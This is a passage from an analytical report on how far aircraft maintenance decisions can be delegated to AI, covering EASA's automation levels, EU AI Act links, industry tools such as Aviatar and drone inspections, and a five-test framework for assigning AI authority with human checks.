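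EASA puts the first version at Level 1, because a planning engineer would still decide when to inspect. Whether it is Level 1A or 1B depends on its output. A weekly report on the aircraft's condition only informs the engineer, while a warning that one area has passed a threshold comes closer to recommending an inspection.

EASA thinks the system could later reach Level 3A and schedule inspections without any human involvement at the CAMO, but only if planners could ignore practical matters such as hangar space and which other tasks to do at the same time. People would still carry out the inspections, and EASA points out that they could always overrule the software by rejecting an inspection it requested or doing one it had not requested.

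This works much better for unnecessary inspections than for missing ones. Suppose the fixed interval is six years. The software brings one aircraft's inspection forward to four years because it flies along a humid coast, and postpones another's to eight because it flies over desert. If the early inspection was unnecessary, inspectors find no corrosion and the airline loses some money. But if the postponement was a mistake, corrosion may grow for two more years, because nobody receives an inspection request to reject and mechanics have no particular reason to open the panel.

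Existing law makes it harder to postpone inspections. If the corrosion inspection were a safety-related task, the CAMO would need the authority's approval for the change to eight years. Software that only brought inspections forward would raise fewer legal and safety problems, but would save the airline less money.

### Helping an inspector read thermographic images

EASA's other example is a portable infrared camera with software that marks suspected damage in composite structure and estimates its type and severity. The software might also recognise which part of the aircraft the image shows and display that area's earlier repairs and allowable damage size. The inspector decides whether the structure is sound, has allowable damage, or needs closer inspection or repair before flight.

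EASA classes this as Level 1B because the software supports the decision, but the inspector makes it and signs off the inspection. EASA expects the software to reduce workload and make inspections more consistent, since inspectors' attention varies over the day and they do much of this work at night.

EASA would restrict each version of an AI system to the structures, materials and damage it was trained for, much as inspectors qualify for particular methods and structures. For example, a version trained to find water in honeycomb panels could not automatically be used on solid laminates.

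EASA also suggests how users could calibrate an image classifier. Inspectors already calibrate conventional equipment on test pieces with artificial defects specified by the manufacturer. For the thermographic software, the manufacturer would define a standard set of images. The user would train the model on them and then show that it classified every standard sample correctly.

This would catch a badly installed or damaged model, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model finds new damage, because a model can memorise the images used to train it. Elsewhere in the Concept Paper, EASA asks developers to keep separate data for training and testing. A calibration set would need the same separation, and it would need to include many different defects.

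Current rules may already allow such a camera. A maintenance organisation can use an alternative to the equipment the manufacturer specifies if it has verified that the alternative is equivalent. EASA reads this as allowing AI equipment with equivalent detection capability, provided that the organisation demonstrates the equivalence to its approving authority.

EASA warns that inspectors may become complacent and check a detail less thoroughly than they do today if the software has classified it as sound. Damage tolerance depends on many of these inspections, so missed damage could affect safety. As long as a person makes the final decision, EASA groups these risks with other human-factors problems, which airlines already handle through their safety management systems.

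This is only partly reassuring, because inspectors could become less careful without any visible change in how they work, as in the circuit-board experiment. A safety management system could address this only if someone measured it.

### Why would higher levels need new rules?

The maintenance regulation is written for maintenance that people do as a series of tasks. They work on the aircraft at a definite time and sign off each task when it is finished, and certifying staff release the aircraft. Level 1 AI fits this pattern, and EASA expects it to need no change to the regulation.

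Level 2 may also fit, but a person would have to sign for work that the software did. If software resets a sensor overnight and records the job as complete, the engineer who signs in the morning needs some way to confirm that the reset worked. EASA thinks the signature requirement may limit what Level 2 systems can do.

Level 3 conflicts with the regulation. EASA says it would replace explicit release by people with "withdrawal from service by systems finding lack of airworthiness". An aircraft now stays on the ground after maintenance until someone signs its release. Under Level 3, it would keep flying until the software found it unairworthy, so a missed defect, a broken sensor or a lost data connection could leave an unsafe aircraft in service. When G-REDL's ground computer failed to display the first warnings, the lack of an alert could have counted as permission to fly under such a rule.

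For thermography, EASA says levels above 1B would be technically possible but would require a different maintenance philosophy and different rules. International agreement would also be difficult because more than a hundred countries register aircraft and oversee their maintenance, some under completely different regulations, while about a dozen are responsible for the design of large aeroplanes.

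At Levels 1 and 2, EASA considers the person using the AI system accountable, as is the case today. It says accountability at Level 3 will need to be considered separately, because the software would have authority that the person had given up.

### What makes the human role workable?

EASA told the September 2026 conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has training, a clear responsibility, suitable alerts, and a way to override the software and recover from its errors. EASA suggested that regulators ask applicants whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

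Issue 02 turns this into objectives for designers, some of which apply only at higher assurance levels. The system should show how confident it is in each output and detect inputs outside the conditions for which its developers guarantee its performance. It should explain results in terms that suit the user's expertise, early enough to be useful. It should record enough data for investigators to work out what the software and the user did.

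With the thermographic camera, this might mean warning the inspector that the panel had not warmed up enough for a reliable reading. Showing why the software marked an area could also help. Such explanations need testing with inspectors, though, because heatmaps helped the Siemens workers catch errors but did not help the radiologists.

Aviation professionals have reservations about AI. Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7 across eight hypothetical uses. Two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. Their concerns included accountability and the loss of skills, and a clear majority wanted stronger oversight by EASA and national authorities. The results cover aviation generally, so they don't show what licensed engineers in particular think.

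### When would an AI tool need qualification?

Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for the work people do with it. In the September 2026 paper, EASA proposed a test for AI tools that approved organisations use. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, it may not need qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

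Suppose the thermographic software examines 500 areas and marks 20.

| What the inspector does | Areas where the airline relies on the software | Qualification under EASA's test |
|---|---|---|
| Examines all 500 with an approved method before seeing the marks | None | Perhaps unnecessary |
| Examines all 500 with the marks visible | Unclear | Depends on whether EASA accepts the check as independent |
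| Examines only the marked areas | 480 | Necessary |

All three arrangements could count as Level 1B, and the inspector signs in all three. The test therefore shows a difference that the AI levels don't capture, because an inspector can have full authority over a decision and still rely on the software for most of the evidence.

EASA's paper does not define an independent check. An inspector who has already seen an all-clear is less likely to look carefully, so the middle arrangement probably shouldn't count as fully independent. The paper also does not specify what evidence would be required for qualification or who would assess it.

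If inspectors still examine every area themselves, the software may improve safety but saves them little time. An airline can save time by having them examine only the marked areas, but under the test it must first pay for evidence that the software rarely misses damage. For a crack that could destroy the aircraft, that evidence might require hundreds or thousands of real examples.

Corrosion predictions are harder to verify when software uses them to postpone an inspection than when it uses them to bring one forward. An early inspection shows whether the prediction was right, but nobody can fully verify a prediction that justifies a delay without doing the inspection the airline hoped to avoid. An airline that used the software to postpone safety-related inspections would therefore need to have it qualified under EASA's test.

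EASA is still working on this subject. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027. The slides name visual inspection and troubleshooting as uses of AI in maintenance.

### How does the EU AI Act reach maintenance?

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets general requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

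Those duties would suit the thermographic camera well, but Article 14 does not apply to it directly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law, the Basic Regulation. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it makes certain later aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. An airline would have to follow those rules.

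EASA anticipated this approach in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), while the Act was still a draft, and expected the requirements to enter future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. Waller's slides link EASA's ethics objectives to several articles of the Act, including Article 14, and cover the risk of de-skilling. They move over-reliance from the ethics assessment to the guidance on human factors.

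This indirect route has advantages because aviation already has licensed staff, authorised signatures and independent inspections, and a general law on AI does not address how these work together. But "taking into account" leaves more room for interpretation than direct compliance would. The term "safety component" may also be difficult to apply. Software that controls part of an aircraft in flight could plainly be one, but a camera used only in the hangar is harder to classify, even if inspectors depend on it to find cracks.

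In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EASA's September 2026 paper still described Article 108 as the link between the two laws.

### Which AI rules are still proposals?

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA's page on the proposal describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the Act's high-risk requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and deal with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology.

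These specifications are general. A second proposal, which matters more to an airline's maintenance department, is supposed to fit them into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists Regulation 1321/2014 among the laws EASA intends to amend. The second proposal could therefore settle whether a CAMO may let software schedule inspections, or what an engineer must check before signing for work done by a Level 2 system.

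That proposal is late. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the part covering the areas named in Article 108 for the first quarter of 2026, and a part covering other areas, such as aerodromes, for the fourth. But on 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the second proposal was still to come. EASA had also not yet published its responses to the comments on the first proposal.

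Guidance on Level 3 has developed faster. In June EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI, including systems that reason from explicit rules. It covers operations in which the user is remote or absent. In earlier slides on the plan for this issue, EASA paired Level 3A with human supervision and Level 3B with measures to reduce the risk of unsupervised automation. The slides also listed a possible further level for autonomous AI, with a question mark beside it.

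An airline reading all these documents in September 2026 would have found that they carried very different legal weight.

| Document | Status in September 2026 | Effect on maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1321/2014 | Binding law | Requires human sign-off and release |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with obligations taking effect in stages | Reaches maintenance through aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, with comments closed in March | None yet |
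| Second AI proposal | Not yet published | None yet |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published guidance | Indicates what EASA may expect |
| Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, with comments closed on 12 August | Indicates how EASA may approach Level 3 |

Although the Concept Paper is guidance, EASA may refer to it when setting conditions for a particular certification project, and in 2023 it said it was already doing so with the first papers. A company seeking approval for an AI system on an aircraft could therefore have to meet some of the paper's objectives before any general AI rule took effect.

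### American and New Zealand approaches

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for future work, not a regulation, and it has no scale of human authority like EASA's. It advises against treating AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. It also distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning during service.

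That distinction could matter more to a regulator than EASA's level. A Level 1A corrosion model that changed every week might be harder to approve than a Level 2A scheduling tool that never changed, because the version tested before approval would soon be replaced. The FAA's guidance on maintenance credit is more specific than the roadmap about the human role, since it limits who may judge from monitoring data alone that a system is safe.

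New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority describes AI by the role it plays in people's work. Ray (2026), in *AI Considerations*, a set of slides for organisations that design aircraft and parts, gives four roles:

- a tool carries out specific commands, and the person does all the thinking;
- an assistant offers options or analysis, which the person checks before deciding;
- a collaborator contributes to complex analysis, and people rely on what it produces;
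- a "role redefiner" makes decisions or acts by itself, and the person oversees it.

The slides' advice creates no new legal duties, but their scale depends more on how much people rely on the AI than EASA's does. On the slides' scale, the thermographic software would be an assistant if the inspector checked every area and a collaborator if the inspector trusted its results for the areas it left unmarked. EASA would classify it as Level 1B in both cases.

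Ray also recommends recording a person's review of each AI-generated output and stating when AI has informed a decision. To counter automation bias, the slides call for both human sign-off and an independent check by another model. For crack detection, a second model would help only if the two models tended to miss different cracks, which is less likely if their developers trained them on the same images.

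## What have airlines and repair shops handed over?

In 2025 and 2026, without waiting for new rules, airlines and repair shops were using AI to sort defect reports, pick out inspection images, search manuals and schedule mechanics. People still decided whether to repair a fault or postpone the repair, and whether to release the aircraft. Most published accounts come from companies that sell or use the software, so they are more reliable about what it does than about how often it is wrong.

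### Warnings from sensors and logbooks

Lufthansa Technik, a German repair company, sells a platform called Aviatar that analyses aircraft data and warns of likely failures. The company has connected about 11,300 aircraft to the family of products that includes Aviatar, according to Lufthansa Group's *Research and development*. That count doesn't show how many airlines act on the warnings.

TUI Airline, which has more than 125 aircraft, uses Aviatar's predictions on all its fleets. In *Transforming repetitive defect detection at TUI Airline with Artificial Intelligence*, Kropp and Graesch (2025) explain that TUI's staff choose which failures to predict by looking at what delays flights most. This is a sensible way to save money, but a dangerous fault that has never delayed a flight may have no alert.

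A newer Aviatar tool, T.REX, searches pilots' and mechanics' technical log entries for repeat defects. A language model translates each entry into English, and a second model removes routine servicing such as oil top-ups. The software then corrects the code for the aircraft system involved and gives each part a standard name, so that "coffee maker" and "espresso machine" count as the same part. By default, it lists any aircraft with three defects under the same code in ten days. Staff in the maintenance control centre, who deal with faults as they arise, read the entries and decide whether to track them as one recurring problem.

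This could be especially useful on TUI's older 737s, which don't send fault messages. But the filters can also hide a pattern. An engine that needs oil unusually often may have a leak, so an airline that filters out top-ups as servicing has to track oil consumption some other way. Wrong codes can also hide a pattern. If software coded each entry correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, about one in seven sets of three related defects would contain a wrong code and fall short of the threshold.

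Southwest Airlines has used a similar coding tool, from the company AIXI, since 2022. It covers every defect record, including findings from heavy checks, which many airlines only sample. Lott and Byrd (2025), in *Southwest Airlines realizes the Power of historic data and digital maintenance*, report an accuracy of at least 95%. Byrd runs AIXI. Without an error rate for the manual coding that the tool replaced, the figure isn't enough to tell whether the records improved.

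AIXI has built a second tool on these records that shows technicians the likely fixes for a defect. In one example, mechanics had replaced one part 63% of the time, but the tool estimated only a 16% chance that this repair would be the final fix. A list that ranked repairs by how often mechanics made them would have put a poor one at the top. Even the 16% is uncertain, because an intermittent fault may not recur for a while after a repair that didn't fix it.

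### Inspection images

GE Aerospace uses AI software to help technicians capture images of turbine blades inside engines and to suggest which images to review. AviTrader (2025) reported that GE was introducing it at more than a dozen of its own repair shops and to customers who service the LEAP engine, after three years of use on the larger GEnx. GE Aerospace says the software halves inspection time and makes inspections more accurate and consistent. To judge whether the faster inspections are safe, an airline would also need to know how much damage appears in the images technicians no longer review and how much they missed before.

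Delta Air Lines' drones photograph a single-aisle aircraft in less than 90 minutes, according to Aviation Week, while manual inspections average about 16 hours. Delta's maintenance staff still have to review every image, so the two figures don't measure the same job. The head of Mainblades, which supplied the drones, says users take 20 to 30 seconds to review each photo. At 25 seconds each, 800 photos would take one person more than five and a half hours, although Delta's staff save time by starting the review while the drone is still flying.

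To win approval, Delta compared drone inspections with traditional ones across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types. It sent the data to the FAA in autumn 2023, and the agency accepted the method in early 2024. That acceptance covers only Delta. When a manufacturer adds drone inspections to its maintenance manual, every operator of the aircraft type can use them, but manufacturers usually approve one task or type at a time.

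The same technology can have a different status in different countries. In 2024, Switzerland's aviation authority approved Jet Aviation to use images from its drone and AI system for general visual inspections (Jet Aviation, 2026). The company introduced the system in the United States in May 2026, but only for inspections that the rules do not require, such as those before an aircraft sale or for an insurance claim.

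FL Technics, a Lithuanian repair company, uses AI to assess damage on the outside of aircraft during base maintenance. Its CAMO department uses other AI tools to automate compliance checks, search documents and analyse data. FL Technics' *Entrusting Flight Safety to AI* (2026) gives no error rates, and in it the chief executive, Žilvinas Lapinskas, says there is not yet enough evidence that AI meets the company's standards for efficiency, safety and turnaround time. The compliance checks need particular care because if software wrongly reports that an overdue inspection is complete, the inspection may never reach a mechanic's work list.

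### Searching 34,000 pages

The American company webAI sells a manual search tool, Frontline, that runs on an iPad without an internet connection. It gives the technician an answer and the source page. Customers that don't allow generated text can choose to see only the pages.

webAI (2026) reports 88.9% accuracy on 166 questions about US Air Force manuals. At that rate, a technician who asked 37 questions during an engine change would get about four wrong answers. An airline's manuals might be easier or harder to search, but the source page is clearly an essential part of the product.

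The company's best-known figure is a cut in search time from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes* explains that this covers only the time spent searching during one engine change at an unnamed European regional operation. The 16-hour figure is hard to reconstruct, because webAI's *The future of frontline work in aviation* describes 37 trips to the documentation at around 15 minutes each, which comes to a little over nine hours.

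The 20-minute figure is also puzzling, because it leaves only 32 seconds for each of 37 searches. If checking that a page was complete, current and right for the aircraft took two minutes, 37 checks would take 74 minutes. That would still be a large saving, but an airline that planned its work around 20 minutes could pressure technicians to skip the checks.

Contracts can also limit these tools. At a conference session reported in AviationPros' *How to Optimize Data Management and Access to Enable Predictive Maintenance* (2026), an audience member said the terms of use for aircraft manuals prohibited uploading them to another company. Kris Volrath of Veryon, which sells maintenance software, agreed and added that users may search a manual but may not summarise or change it. Software that runs on the airline's own devices avoids the upload, but its written answers could still count as summaries.

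### Matching mechanics to aircraft

In June 2026 Aer Lingus was introducing AISmartPlan, which produces a maintenance schedule from flight times, aircraft availability and staffing. It assigns engineers to aircraft, and planners can rearrange the schedule by dragging tasks on screen. In Future Travel Experience's *IAG strengthens operational innovation with AISmartPlan deployment at Aer Lingus* (2026), the airline's planning manager says that work that took hours each day now takes minutes, "with far greater confidence in the outcome".

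A useful comparison would measure quality rather than confidence. It would count late tasks, last-minute changes and postponed repairs before and after the change, and check for less obvious problems, such as schedules that give one mechanic the same job on both engines.

IAG, which owns Aer Lingus, has also developed a tool for engine maintenance. According to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*, it assesses millions of scenarios and suggests the most efficient programme for each engine. It too only makes suggestions, but these could affect safety more than a shift roster would.

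### What happens if people ignore the software?

Staff can ignore any of these systems without breaking a maintenance rule, as long as they still do the required work. The table lists the likely consequences under the existing rules.

| System | If nobody acts on its output | Effect on required tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Aviatar's warnings and repeat-defect lists | A part may fail in service, or a recurring fault may continue | None; staff must still repair or properly postpone each reported defect |
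| GE's blade inspection tool | Technicians choose which images to review without its help | The inspection remains, but the tool influences how people do it |
| FL Technics's compliance checks | Staff check the records themselves | None directly, but a false "complete" could hide an overdue task |
| webAI's manual search | Technicians search the manual in the usual way | None |
| AISmartPlan | Planners build the schedule by hand | Can change who does a task and when, within the approved limits |

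None of these systems is authorized to remove a required task, but AI can help people make the case for changing one. Thomas Hagy, a maintenance manager at the American charter company FlyExclusive, told the conference session about giving an AI tool the records of 120 inspections of the same kind and asking how many had found a problem. Hagy took the result to the manufacturer, which agreed to a longer interval between inspections.

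The manufacturer made the decision, so this was not automation in EASA's sense. But the decision depended partly on a count produced by AI, which Hagy did not give. Even if all 120 inspections had found nothing, the true rate of findings could still be as high as about 2.5% per inspection, at 95% confidence. That evidence might be plenty for a cabin fitting but would be far too little for a part like Alaska 261's jackscrew. An AI tool could also overlook one badly worded entry and report no findings when there was one.

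Southwest uses its AI-coded records in a similar way when it adjusts its maintenance programme. Lott argues that including every record removes doubts about whether a sample represents the fleet. It does, but a consistent coding error would affect the full set of records just as it would a sample.

### Living with false alarms

Airlines can reject a warning or let it expire. Boeing's engineers treat a high rate of either as a sign of a poor alert, but Sindewald and colleagues caution that missing data or a shortage of spares can make a good alert look bad. For example, if an airline let eight in ten warnings expire because it had no replacement valves, making the software less sensitive would hide real faults without fixing the shortage.

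Engineers monitor new alerts during a settling-in period to check whether the alerts appear more or less often than expected. An early warning may also be useful to an engineer planning next month's work but only distract a controller trying to get tonight's flights out.

Alerts that are no longer useful can make staff tired of warnings and distrustful of the remaining ones. Sindewald and colleagues therefore want a review board that includes representatives of maintenance staff to decide when to retire an alert and record why. Boeing says it has already changed the logic and frequency of some alerts to suit airlines and reduce clutter. Fewer alerts are easier to manage, but removing alerts improves safety only if most of those removed were false.

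Frank Martens, who sells Aviatar for Lufthansa Technik, says in *Digital Twins and Threads in Action* (Careless, 2026) that the return on such tools depends on each airline's procedures for reacting to the information. One airline's savings are therefore a poor predictor of another's.

### "Things that have to be 100%"

At a business aviation conference in Miami in November 2026, Matt Liotta, FlyExclusive's chief business officer, argued that some tasks are unsuitable for AI however accurate it becomes. He said it might reach 99.99% accuracy but never 100%, and "there are things that have to be 100%". In an example reported in AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026), he said a person asked to complete the phrase "cleared for runway" would not guess a number, but an AI model would.

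Liotta would instead have the AI call a deterministic tool, meaning software that always gives the same output for the same input, and work with the result. Jeff Reis of MyFlight Advisor, who has used neural networks for about 30 years, told the same panel that generative AI is often more than a problem needs. Reis uses simpler statistical models for decisions on whether a flight should go.

The panel mostly discussed flight operations, but the argument also applies to some maintenance work. The date when an inspection falls due and the torque for a fitting each have one right answer, which a database can return every time if its contents are correct. Counting findings in 120 structured records is the same kind of task, so under Liotta's rule an ordinary database query would be a better choice than the AI count that a colleague at FlyExclusive used.

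The rule is less helpful for finding cracks, because even the best inspector in the FAA's Boeing 737 study missed some. For that task, it makes more sense to compare miss rates with and without AI.

Liotta considered complacency the bigger danger. Liotta said users check the answers at first, but then "you get a little bit lazy because it's always right", until someone else finds the mistake. Liotta admitted to having been caught out several times. Hagy and Aaron Esparza, a maintenance director at DV Aviation, likewise told the earlier session that people must verify AI's output, and Hagy warned against letting it work completely autonomously yet. In *FL Technics CEO on Why AI Can't Replace Human Engineers* (Ahmad, 2026), Lapinskas says AI can provide documents and information, but a person decides what to do.

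### The case for handing over more

Some people in the industry want to hand more over to AI. Dean Hawley, a licensed aircraft engineer who now works as an aviation surveyor, argued for this at an IATA conference in March 2026. His slides, *AI & Robotics* (Hawley, 2026), use the 737 MAX cooling-air valve as an example. Once software predicts that a valve will fail, Hawley says, AI can "autonomously create work cards, order spares and create shipping documents". He lists lower costs, greater accuracy and freedom from human limitations such as sickness among the benefits. He also describes a Lufthansa Technik robot that can map damage on a composite wing and cut away material for a repair.

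The valve example suits this argument because preparing the paperwork automatically gets the part to the right airport sooner, and an unnecessary order costs money without endangering anyone, as long as a mechanic tests the old valve before removing it. But the example starts with a successful prediction, so it doesn't cover a valve whose failure the software missed. Software can also be out of action, as happened with G-REDL's locked data card.

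AISmartPlan's founder, Nicolas Grondin, wants to "fully automate maintenance planning", while Matthieu Claybrough of the drone company Donecle wants AI to clear the easy images, perhaps 500 of 1,000 pictures of a large aircraft, so that technicians can concentrate on the rest. Claybrough argues that AI is better than people at spotting small damage but worse at noticing anything unusual. If so, people would have no chance to notice anything unusual in the pictures the software removes. Claybrough doesn't expect fully qualified AI to complete inspection tasks before about 2028.

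Len Beauchemin, a maintenance consultant quoted in NBAA's *Predictive AI Systems Could Revolutionize Aviation Maintenance* (2024), says operators keep doing too many useless maintenance tasks because they have always done them. Cutting those tasks could save money, and it could also improve safety because mechanics would have fewer chances to repeat a mistake like the one on Eastern 855. But Beauchemin wants AI to complement scheduled maintenance, and insists that it must never lower the present standard of airworthiness.

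### Would anyone know if AI caused a maintenance error?

None of these companies describes an AI recommendation that contributed to a maintenance error, but promotional articles and conference talks are unlikely places to find one. Official defect reports could miss such a case too. If a search tool gives the wrong torque for a fitting and the fitting later leaks, the mechanic who finds the leak will probably report a loose fitting and how they fixed it. The report will mention the tool only if somebody knows that the first mechanic used it and thinks to include it.

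Voluntary reports, in which mechanics describe their own mistakes, are more likely to reveal the cause, but people can report only the errors they notice. A technician who spots a wrong answer and opens the correct page may not think the error is worth reporting, even though many such cases would show that the tool was unreliable.

A missed defect is harder still to trace. If inspectors find a crack two years after software passed the same area, the report will describe the crack, but to connect it to the software, an investigator would need the old image, the software's output and a record of which version the airline was using. The investigator would also need to know how often airlines use the tool, because five errors in 500 inspections would be much more worrying than five in five million.

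At Southwest, AI also assigns the codes that analysts use to find related defects. A consistent coding error could scatter similar reports across several categories, making the effects of the error harder to find.

Airlines could make these errors easier to trace by recording the AI's output and software version in the work order, along with what the mechanic decided and later found. If an answer proved wrong, engineers could then search for every other aircraft for which mechanics had received it.

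## How far can each maintenance decision be delegated?

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, lists predictive maintenance among the jobs that AI could do without routine human involvement, and keeps high-consequence decisions for people. In aircraft maintenance, these categories overlap, because the same software could order a spare valve or postpone an inspection that would have found a crack. Ordering a valve by mistake leaves the airline with a spare part it didn't need, while wrongly postponing the inspection could lead to the loss of an aircraft. It therefore makes more sense to set the level of delegation for each decision than for predictive maintenance as a whole.

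### Five tests

Five questions help to show how much authority an AI system could have over a decision:

1. What is the worst credible result of an error?
2. Would another barrier catch the error in time?
3. Can someone undo the action before the aircraft flies?
4. Could one error affect many aircraft?
5. How much evidence is there for this exact use?

A rare result can still be credible. Inspectors seldom found cracks in fan disks, but one such crack caused the crash of United 232. A barrier counts only if it still works when the AI is wrong. A scheduled inspection of the same part qualifies, unless the inspector checks only the areas the AI flagged. Someone must also know that an action was a mistake before they can undo it. An engineer can cancel an unnecessary work order until a mechanic starts the job, but nobody has a reason to cancel an all-clear on a cracked part until someone discovers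 the crack.

Errors that repeat across jobs are more dangerous than independent errors at the same rate. Suppose one engine job in 1,000 goes wrong. If two mechanics each work on one of an aircraft's two engines and make mistakes independently, both engines are affected about one time in a million. If the mistake is in an AI-written instruction that both mechanics follow, both engines are affected one time in 1,000.

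The evidence has to match the part, the type of damage, the equipment and the software version. *HAIF* (2026), a general framework for dividing work between people and AI, lets an AI system gain authority over a task only through evidence collected while it had less authority over that same task. The framework also covers the consequences of an error and how easily people can verify the output, but not whether an error would repeat. Repeated errors matter more to an airline with 200 identical aircraft than to most offices.

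A good answer to one question can't always make up for a bad answer to another. For example, being able to cancel an action does little to justify delegating it if an error could destroy the aircraft and no other barrier would catch that error.

### Applying the tests to seven decisions

The two tables below are analysis and have no legal force. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) points out that a system may be capable of making a decision but not have permission to make it. Existing rules reserve several of the decisions in the tables for authorised people or the regulator.

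| Decision | Worst credible result of an error | Would another barrier catch it? | Can someone undo it before flight? | Could it affect many aircraft? | Evidence for this use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling hangar work | An overdue safety task, or one mechanic repeating a mistake on both engines | Usually, if separate software checks due dates and staffing limits | Yes | Yes | Easy to collect, because problems show up within days |
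| Ranking alerts | A dangerous fault sits at the bottom of the list | Only if inspectors still examine the part | Yes, if someone reads that far | Yes | Good on false alarms, poor on missed defects |
| Ordering an extra inspection | A mechanic damages or wrongly reassembles a sound part | Often, through an independent inspection or engine test | Yes, until work starts | Yes, if the order covers a fleet | Fairly good, because each inspection tests the prediction |
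| Deferring a defect | The aircraft flies with a dangerous fault | Sometimes, if the pilot questions it | Yes, until departure | Yes, if software misreads a rule | Limited |
| Judging damage within limits | A crack grows until the structure breaks | Perhaps not before the next inspection | Yes, but nobody may see a reason to | Yes | Poor for rare cracks |
| Lengthening an interval | Wear continues to failure | Often not, because the change removes a barrier | The interval, yes; the extra wear, no | Yes, the whole fleet | Slow to collect, and poor for rare failures |
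| Signing a release | An unairworthy aircraft flies | Only if the fault is visible before flight | Yes, until departure | Yes | No established record |

These answers suggest the following division of work.

| Decision | AI's possible authority | Human check | When to withdraw the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling hangar work | Make and change the plan within fixed limits | A planner handles exceptions and reviews changes to safety tasks | The plan breaks a limit or a required task becomes overdue |
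| Ranking alerts | Order the list, but delete nothing | An engineer regularly examines a sample from the bottom | A serious fault turns up among low-ranked alerts |
| Ordering an extra inspection | Order checks that disturb nothing; recommend the rest | An engineer approves any disassembly and watches the workload | Too few inspections find anything, or required work slips |
| Deferring a defect | Find the rule and draft the deferral | An authorised person examines the defect and reads the rule | The software cites the wrong rule, or staff approve planted errors |
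| Judging damage within limits | Measure the damage and hold the part for another examination | An inspector examines the part before seeing the result | The software misses damage beyond limits, or the equipment changes |
| Lengthening an interval | Analyse records and propose a change | Engineers and, where required, the authority decide | Inspectors find more wear than predicted |
| Signing a release | None; it may collect evidence and flag gaps | Certifying staff decide and sign | It reports unfinished work as complete |

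The AI gets the most freedom in scheduling because an airline can write down the limits in advance, such as the latest date for each task and a ban on assigning one mechanic to both engines. A conventional program can then reject any plan that breaks them. The answers in the table would no longer apply if planners let the AI change these limits, because that is a different decision from scheduling within them.

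Deferring a defect also involves written rules, which are set out in the minimum equipment list. People misapply the list, and UK CAA (2026) includes this among the risks that airworthiness managers report. Software could help by finding the right item and its conditions. But the rules apply to the actual fault on the aircraft, and the log may describe it badly. If a pilot reports a "slow valve" and the real problem is a leaking hot-air duct, the software could apply the valve's rule correctly and still clear an unsafe aircraft to fly.

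A human check on deferrals could also become a formality. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on AI developers, suggests measuring how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals. A maintenance manager could plant ten deferrals that cite the wrong rule, while making sure none reaches a real aircraft. If staff approve four of them, the airline should stop counting their approval as a reliable barrier.

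AI could assist the process manufacturers already use to lengthen maintenance intervals. AIN (2026) reports that Textron Aviation extended a calendar interval from 12 months on an earlier Citation business jet to 18 months on the new Ascend. Textron based the longer interval on engineering changes as well as data from the older fleet. Bombardier says an industry steering committee reviews changes to its intervals, which can become shorter as well as longer. AI could prepare the data for such a committee much faster, but it would still take just as long for wear to show whether the new interval was safe.

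Someone must also have the power to withdraw the AI's authority. In an air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, controllers can override individual recommendations, while supervisors decide whether to switch the system off. An airline could similarly have an inspector immediately reject a doubtful result on one aircraft, and have a manager outside the production department decide whether to suspend the software across the fleet.

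### Why is adding an inspection usually safer than removing one?

When software adds inspections to a maintenance programme, existing safeguards stay in place and the results help the airline identify the software's mistakes. Suppose the software makes 100 changes and gets five wrong. If every change added an inspection, the airline has done five unnecessary inspections and can see which they were. If every change removed one, five aircraft missed an inspection they needed, and the airline doesn't know which aircraft they were.

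This is a reason to give AI more freedom to add work than to remove it, but the rule depends on inspections being harmless, and they aren't always.

On the night of 22 February 1995, a British Midland engineer had to use a borescope to inspect the turbines in both engines of a Boeing 737. The shift had four people instead of six, and two of them, including this engineer, were working extra nights. A controller from the airline's base maintenance department, which was also short of staff, took over the job after a verbal briefing. The controller and a fitter inspected both engines, but nobody refitted the covers over the drives used to turn the engines by hand, and nobody ran the engines afterwards, although the manual required this run. The paperwork recorded the inspections as complete.

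The next day, both engines lost almost all their oil as the aircraft climbed. The crew diverted to Luton and shut the engines down during the landing roll, and nobody was hurt. The AAIB's *Report on the incident to a Boeing 737-400, G-OBMM near Daventry* (1996), by Britain's air accident investigators, found that the airline's engineers had long been departing from the borescope procedure. The maintenance programme required these routine inspections every 750 hours, and that day they created a greater danger than any fault they were meant to find.

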